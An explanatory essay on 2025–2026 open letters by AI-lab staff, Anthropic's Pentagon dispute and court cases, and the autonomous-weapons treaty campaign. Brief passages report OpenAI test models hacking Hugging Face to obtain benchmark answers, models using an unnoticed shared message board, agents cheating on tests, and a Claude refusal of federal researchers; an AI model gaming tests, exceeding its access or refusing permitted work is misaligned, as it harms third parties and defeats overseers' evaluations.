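The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement makes a severe demand, but a very wide range of people signed it, including Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. Its two conditions help explain this, because people can sign whether they want superintelligence eventually or think the conditions will never be met.

The statement leaves out who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would measure scientific consensus, and what would count as superintelligence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected at the time that nobody could turn such statements into policy, and called them counterproductive. Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed Pacing the Frontier. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ball's reason for signing, which was that he did not know whether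 slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

No government has enacted the prohibition, but the alliance of left and right has lasted. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include the Future of Life Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies.

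### Pacing the Frontier

The letter of 28 July 2026 came from people who were building advanced AI and intended to continue. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI was testing them on.

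The breach gave the letter a larger audience. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research could outrun control, and concludes that society may need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The letter therefore asks the US government to help develop them.

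They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support the pause, rather than to pause now.

The letter also does not describe the tools for verifying an agreement. Checking that a competitor was keeping to it would be the hardest part, and thezvi points to work that MIRI has shared on this problem. One finding is that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information about how it ran them. An inspector could then rerun a sample of a company's declared computation and check whether the results match. This would help to catch false declarations, but not undeclared computation.

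### One word at a time

Thezvi judges that the drafters could not have said more without losing important signatories. In Thezvi's view, they kept those signatories by asking for preparation instead of action, writing "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and not spelling out how bad the worst outcome could be.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went through the text clause by clause and found it too soft. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Thezvi also prefers this wording but supports the drafters' decision, because many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop". The two also disagree about a clause on building on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares thinks the drafters were pretending that the situation is under control, while thezvi thinks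 they were trying to sell the request to the White House, which could then treat it as a continuation of its own policy.

Signatories' comments on the site show that people with very different views signed the same wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll says an indefinite ban may become necessary. Dawn Song of Meta calls deliberate pacing heavy-handed and thinks the world may never need it. In the first day's comments, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic says the current pace is not yet dangerous, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead. Lauren Deason of Meta supports the effort but says much more clarity is needed on what pacing means. A government that built the tools and then tried to use them could not count on support from all of these signatories.

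Many readers missed the distinction that the signatures depended on. Gold reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and Deseret News (2026) summed up the request as "Slow down". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* more accurately reported that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

### Who signed, and how anyone can tell

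A copy of the list from 28 July shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everywhere else. Almost nobody from Musk's AI company signed. The list grew slowly after that. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 names on 2 August, and Deseret News reported 1,376 ten days later. Staff had circulated the letter privately, so most of the signatures were collected before its release.

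Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reprints, compared the signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. By that evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. A much larger share of the companies' leaders signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The other signatories include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer as well as researchers.

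An employees' letter carries more weight than a public petition only if the signatories are employees. Of the first day's signatories, 867 gave a name and an employer, often with a job title, which colleagues and reporters can check. The other 267, nearly a quarter, appear as "Anonymous" beside the name of a company, and the public has only the organisers' word that they work there. The organisers also had some say in how names appear. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon says that he signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred his pseudonym.

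Anonymous signing also makes a demand easier to support, because people who agree with the text but fear the consequences of saying so can sign. However, anonymous signatures add to the count without lending the letter the signers' reputations, and a colleague who is wondering whether to speak up cannot tell who else has.

### Two companies behind their own staff

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter on the day of its release. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage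 risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking Washington for something their employers also wanted, so they did not need the bargaining power that staff can use against a reluctant management. OpenAI's role in the wording makes the letter better evidence of what the companies would accept than of what their staff believe.

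The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta was divided, with its chief scientist signing on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the discourse of rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg argued that broad access to powerful AI protects people against control by a few companies and governments. Four days earlier, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had helped rally support for a letter in defence of open-weight models. Microsoft led that effort, and 235 companies and organisations had signed by early August, including OpenAI, which had backed both causes within days. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the dispute as one between people who fear concentrated control and people who fear that dangerous capabilities will spread.

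Open-weight models also make it harder in practice to pace AI development. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had just reached the level of the leading American systems. If such a model can help with AI research, people who already have copies can continue that research even if a handful of companies slow down.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. The letter partly addresses this, because the signatories want an international effort and say that no country will slow down alone. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, thinks that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China is the far greater threat. Catalini's question is therefore an objection to a slowdown by American companies, which the signatories did not propose, but their tools would still have to solve the problem it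 raises. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* doubts that Washington will try, given its hostility to international collaboration.

### What came after July

Within days, Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, connected the letter to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, then examined the letter's claims in a report for policymakers and concluded that some preparatory action was warranted. Both responses refer to the letter, so it had some influence on what people in Washington discussed.

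Other events came after the employees' letter but were not clearly a response to it. On 3 September, five state legislators asked the frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with terms that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) shares the letter's vocabulary but does not cite it. The legislators cite reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests as their reason, and they ask the companies to act, whereas the employees had asked the government. Such coordination carries legal risk, and two weeks later subscribers brought an antitrust suit over company leaders' support for a slowdown.

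The White House signed an accord with AI companies at the end of September, but it had already been restricting the release of new models for two months before the letter. Axios traces its role as gatekeeper to April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Thezvi also reports, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, which the company discovered only after the Hugging Face breach. With so many shocks in one summer, nobody can isolate the letter's effect.

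### Do the letters inflate the technology?

The charge of hype dates from the pause letter. Its drafters asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us, and their first footnote cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, replied within days that the letter spread hype about powerful digital minds. They argued that the harm comes from what companies do with automated systems, and that talk of minds draws attention away from the people responsible. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) that the letter exaggerated what the models could do.

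This criticism was stronger in 2023 than it is now, after the Hugging Face breach. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, also writes in his comment that the models do more of his team's work every month.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes, because researchers also wait for computing power and experimental results. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers the effect of that automation on the speed of progress, and its risks, less well understood. The companies' own forecasts used to be cautious. Gizmodo quotes Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that by March 2028 AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

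### Whom the letters serve

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Costly rules would hurt small competitors more than large ones. Critics repeated the accusation in July 2026, though The Next Web notes that nobody has proved this was the companies' motive.

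Almost any demand in an open letter benefits some of the people who sign it, but their interests differ from letter to letter. A freeze at the level of GPT-4 would have helped companies that were behind OpenAI, and several prominent signatories of the pause letter ran such companies or, like Musk, were starting one. The 2015 letter called for more research, and many of its signatories were professional researchers.

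The signatories' reasons for signing matter because the letters contain very little evidence and ask readers to trust the signatories' judgement. One useful check is whether meeting the demand would require them to give anything up. Neither the extinction statement nor, so far, Pacing the Frontier has required this of the heads of the labs. Amodei has since gone further and called for independent evaluators inside the labs, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Admitting these evaluators would be a better sign of sincerity than signing a letter.

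Pacing could protect the leading companies or hold them back, depending on the rules. A limit on the largest training runs would restrict the leaders first, while an expensive licence for every developer would keep newcomers out. Because the letter specifies neither, its supporters cannot refute the accusation that pacing would protect the leaders. Some supporters share this worry. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines writes that many proposals for a slowdown would give control of AI to a few, and he signed the letter in the hope of finding a better one.

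Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, put the charge of bad faith more simply: "They could just stop." The signatories answer that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful one. That justifies staying in the field, but not waiting for a treaty before doing anything. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach, so short stops are possible. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter and said he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

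### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Bender and her co-authors feared that imagined catastrophes would draw attention away from the exploitation of workers, biased systems and the concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint about the pause letter. If public concern is limited, news coverage of extinction leaves less of it for people wrongly refused loans by an algorithm.

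Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans before collecting the data. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, dealt with its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or stressed its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

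Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. Because participants were randomly assigned headlines, the differences between groups can be attributed to the headlines rather than to the kind of people who choose to read about extinction. The result is evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two kinds of risk.

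Critics of the letters can fairly answer that they were also talking about institutions. People in a survey can worry about several risks at once, but a legislature has a limited number of days, a newspaper has a limited number of reporters, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on research into both extinction and biased software. The experiments also measured concern just after participants read a few headlines, so they did not test the effect of years of such coverage. On legislation, the EU's AI Act is at least one example against the critics. The EU adopted it in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, and it covers software that screens job applicants as well as the most capable general-purpose models.

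## Letters and refusals by people who build AI

People who build AI can sign letters, but they can also stop building it. Belfield uses a definition of bargaining power from labour economics: a side has it if it can impose losses on its opponent for disagreeing, and can avoid or withstand losses of its own. Stephen Hawking's signature brought prestige to the 2015 weapons letter, but armies could ignore him without losing any engineers. The staff who signed Pacing the Frontier did not need to threaten to stop work, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with them. Refusals matter when the two sides disagree, and the best-known ones have concerned military work.

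### Two successes in 2018

In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). They feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, a leading South Korean arms company. Until the matter was settled, they refused to collaborate with any part of the institute, including departments that had nothing to do with weapons. KAIST soon said that it would not work on autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether it had ever planned to, so the boycott may have changed its plans or only obtained a public promise.

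In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's existing contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of the process of finding targets. Google's role had become public in March. Several employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons. In October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

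The victory did not last. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025. The military also continued without Google. Palantir, a data company with large government clients, now supplies Maven, a system that helps soldiers identify possible targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Some staff had seen the weakness of their method by August 2018, when they learned that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China. Two of them, while circulating another protest letter, called the process "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

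### Anthropic's two exceptions

In 2026 the refusal came from Anthropic's management. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

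In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

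Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February and gave a different reason for each exception. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and said that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he said today's models are not reliable enough to run them.

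The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. But negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day the formal letter of designation reached Anthropic, an under secretary at the Pentagon emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

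### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was refusing to allow two uses of its AI, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. By 27 February, more than 200 employees of those two companies had signed an open letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing the same two uses. When the letter had 450 signatures, about half of the signatories had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The number of signatures later grew to nearly a thousand.

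The signatories were trying to solve a bargaining problem. If Google's managers expect OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's terms, refusing them would only lose Google the contract, and OpenAI's managers can reason the same way about Google. The signatories accused the Pentagon of exploiting this fear. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Their list of names showed each company that many people at the other wanted to refuse, though it could not show that the other company's managers would.

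OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, left over the controversy. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Elon Musk's xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

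More than 100 Google employees working on AI wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to demand the same limits as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder. On 27 April more than 560 employees published a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google signed a classified deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract permits "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. It also says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also read the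 contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in the case allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier that an adversary might use to sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic was not such a supplier, that the government should have heard the company before punishing it, and that the punishment was unlawful retaliation for criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of the risks. Lin also found it undisputed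 that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The majority did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none, but it held that the 2018 act does not require one. The dissenting judge thought it does. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

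This fear is consistent with Lin's finding about deployed models, because a developer that cannot change a model in use still decides in training what the next one will refuse. It is harder to say whether the fear was reasonable. The majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a federal agency. Lin described what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She added that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new Claude model before using it, and that the government had not explained why these tests would miss a hidden flaw.

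For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

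### Belfield's two explanations

Belfield, writing in 2020, offers two explanations for why staff won in 2018. One is that AI researchers form an epistemic community, whose recognised expertise gives it authority with officials and managers. The other is that, as workers, they are hard to replace. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made the second point in 2019, when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand.

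For each explanation, Belfield uses five conditions for success. The conditions for experts come from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, and those for workers come from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who study bargaining between employers and unions.

| Condition for success | In 2020, according to Belfield | Belfield's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | | |
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met | Less novel, but still complex and prominent |
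| They have access to decision-makers | Met | Access continues |
| The issue is technical, has respected data and fits existing norms | Mostly met, but no data on the human cost of autonomous weapons | Data improve |
| They act early, or while officials treat the issue as technical | Met | Harder, as the terms of debate settle and politics enters |
| They are credible and more united than their opponents | Mostly met | Credibility lasts, unity uncertain |
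| **Workers** | | |
| The product needs constant upkeep and sells to the public | Favourable | Little change |
| The structure of bargaining helps them | Unfavourable, with few unions and many non-disclosure agreements | Little change |
| Production depends on skilled staff | Favourable | Slightly weaker if research gives way to routine implementation |
| Demand for their labour exceeds supply | Favourable | Supply grows, and demand may too |
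| They are committed to collective action | Fairly strong | Uncertain |

The first condition for workers explains why Google was an easier target than Palantir. Google depends on millions of ordinary users and has to care what they think of it, while Palantir needs to please only a few large clients. On commitment, Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful to society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

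In an appendix, Belfield analyses the dispute a third way, in terms of veto players, whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Belfield counts three in American military AI: the government, the companies' managers and their employees. Change is harder when there are more players, when their positions are further apart, and when each group is united. Belfield suggests that in 2018 officials and managers thought they were the only two players, and so were unprepared when the employees objected.

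### The forecasts in 2026

Belfield expected opportunities for influence to shrink but not disappear. That was a good forecast, particularly about politics. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and the Pentagon treated the company's public statements as a reason for distrust in its memorandum, so speaking out as an expert had become risky. Access to officials continued, as Belfield predicted, and Amodei and the Pentagon exchanged emails for three months, but they did not reach an agreement. Belfield had also warned that people who favoured working with the military might prove more united than those who opposed it, as has happened among the leading companies.

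The workers' position has weakened more than Belfield expected. The April 2026 letter at Google had about a thousand signatures a week later, a third as many as the Maven letter. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had reduced the staff's influence. The former employee also said Google had responded to Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had named mailing lists and chat rooms among the tools that made the protests possible. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new contract.

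AI may also have weakened employees' position by doing part of their work. The same researcher said that protests like the one that ended Google's work on Maven have become harder to mount as automation reduces headcounts. This is plausible, especially at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. If a model can do the routine programming, a walkout by programmers causes less delay. But the evidence so far is the opinion of a few people, and layoffs and the loss of internal forums would have reduced the number of signatures anyway. Automation could also strengthen the position of a few senior researchers, if more of a company's progress comes to depend on their judgement about what to try next.

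Few employees have withheld any work, so their power is largely untested. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, had tried a one-person strike that April, using sick leave and holiday. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she concluded petitions were not enough and that "we should have gone on strike this year". Her colleagues had reason to hesitate, because Google had fired American employees who protested in 2024 against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Liguori told the BBC that people were afraid of retaliation. Google says it has strict policies against retaliation.

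Belfield's model of veto players also leaves out the government's power to punish. In the model, a player who refuses keeps things as they are. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's evidence to the court that its refusal could lead to the cancellation of contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Google's managers could point to this when their staff objected. To win, the staff would have had to threaten Google with a greater loss than the Pentagon could.

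DeepMind employees in London may yet gain a better way to bargain with their employer. They want the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite to represent them, largely because of military contracts. In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98% were in favour, Computer Weekly reported, but there had been no vote of all employees. In May DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to trigger a ballot that would bind the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED.

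Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that about 1,200 employees would soon vote in a union ballot. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Winning the ballot would not by itself give them that right, because DeepMind says the unions have asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday.

### Should elected governments decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove Amodei, let alone an engineer at Google, the way they can remove a president.

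Amodei agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose a contractor that suits it better, and he offered to help it switch. A supplier who declines a sale has no veto as long as others will sell, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. Judge Lin also treated the Pentagon's freedom to pick its supplier as undisputed, and ruled only against the wider punishment.

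The objection is stronger against the Google and OpenAI employees, because they wanted all the leading suppliers to refuse together. If they had succeeded, a few private companies would have decided what the US military could do with frontier AI, at least until Congress or the courts forced them to supply it. The employees could reply that a joint refusal would have moved the decision from a contract negotiation to a public debate, but a government that needed the technology urgently might not have had time for that debate.

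The subject of the refusal also matters. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets is a technical question, and the people who built it are better placed than a minister to answer it. They can refuse on that ground without taking over policy, just as an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge. Surveillance is different because Amodei objected to something that he accepted may be legal, and in a democracy the legislature is responsible for changing such a law. Anthropic's refusal would give Congress time to act, but if Congress chose not to, the company would be enforcing a rule that no legislature had passed.

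### Will others take the contract?

At least six companies accepted terms like those Anthropic rejected, so in 2026 its refusal changed who supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could do. The refusal may even have made things worse, if companies that worried less about the two uses replaced the one that worried most. Resignations have a similar drawback. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher who left in October, had doubted that Google could oversee how the military used its models, and DeepMind now has one fewer employee to raise that concern.

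Protest might still improve the contract terms that other companies accept. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's contained none. OpenAI had faced a customer boycott and far more public criticism than Google. This is weak evidence that protest helped, because OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and other clauses may undo the guarantee.

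There is also a case for refusing early. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but worried more about the precedent. Companies that accept "all lawful purposes" now will find it much harder to tighten the terms once models can fly a weapon.

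## From a campaign to treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons began among academics. In 2009 a few of them, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which spent its first years mostly warning other experts. Diplomats took little notice until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began public work in 2013, and by May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

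Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who have compared this campaign with earlier ones, trace one organisation's importance to the role that Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross play as gatekeepers in disarmament. Governments started to regulate small arms after the gatekeepers took an interest, while efforts to regulate depleted uranium, which the gatekeepers neglected, made no progress. The gatekeepers may also choose causes that look winnable, so part of their apparent influence could be good judgement.

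Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, raised autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in the summer of 2013. CCW states held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The researchers' letters of 2015 and 2017 brought publicity, but Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit the campaign with getting the subject onto the UN's arms control agenda.

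### Work inside the talks

Campaigners attend CCW meetings as observers. They can usually speak and submit papers but can't take part in decisions, so they have to persuade the diplomats who can. They brief delegations, lobby ministries at home and hold events in the breaks between sessions. The UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists one event that the campaign held over lunch on 4 March 2026 for delegates to the experts' talks.

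From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. On 28 January 2026 he went through his latest changes with observers in an online consultation. Acheson (2026) described the consultation for readers outside the talks in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. One section of the draft listed measures that states should take, "in addition to their legal obligations", to prevent harm over a weapon's whole life.

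Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for the deletion of those six words. Many states already have a legal duty to review new weapons, and the phrase made the whole section seem to carry no weight compared with the rest of the text. Five weeks later, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for the same deletion and argued that the measures should themselves become legal obligations. If the draft became a treaty, a phrase like this could determine whether an army had to test its weapons or was only encouraged to.

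### How one state can block

The CCW's consensus rule gives each of its 128 member states a veto. The rule also applies to the agenda and the rules of procedure, so a state can stop a meeting before any discussion of weapons begins.

Human Rights Watch's *Ringing the Alarm on Killer Robots* (2019) reports that 30 states wanted a ban in 2019. Russia and the United States would not accept any step towards a treaty, and the meeting gave the experts two more years to develop a "normative and operational framework". At the Review Conference of December 2021, the five-yearly meeting that can set the CCW's direction, 40 countries wanted new law. The conference agreed only to ten days of further talks in 2022, and Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for this. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. By the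 end of 2022 Stop Killer Robots was calling the CCW deadlocked.

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for a treaty by 2026. CCW states responded by asking the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and to report in 2026. They did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this timetable left no time to negotiate a treaty before the deadline.

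Disputes over procedure got worse after that. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia refused to confirm the rules for the November 2024 meeting unless observers' participation was restricted. The other states met informally instead. A year later, the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 Review Conference, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* suggests that few delegations wanted the job.

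### The votes in New York

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have brought a resolution to its disarmament committee, the First Committee, each year since 2023. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes on them record the position of every country, including those outside the CCW.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
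|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the secretary-general on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations |

Support has stayed near 160 votes while the resolutions have moved from requesting a report to requesting negotiations, which is some progress. Russia voted against all four resolutions, and the United States opposed only the last two. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the five opponents in 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and China abstained.

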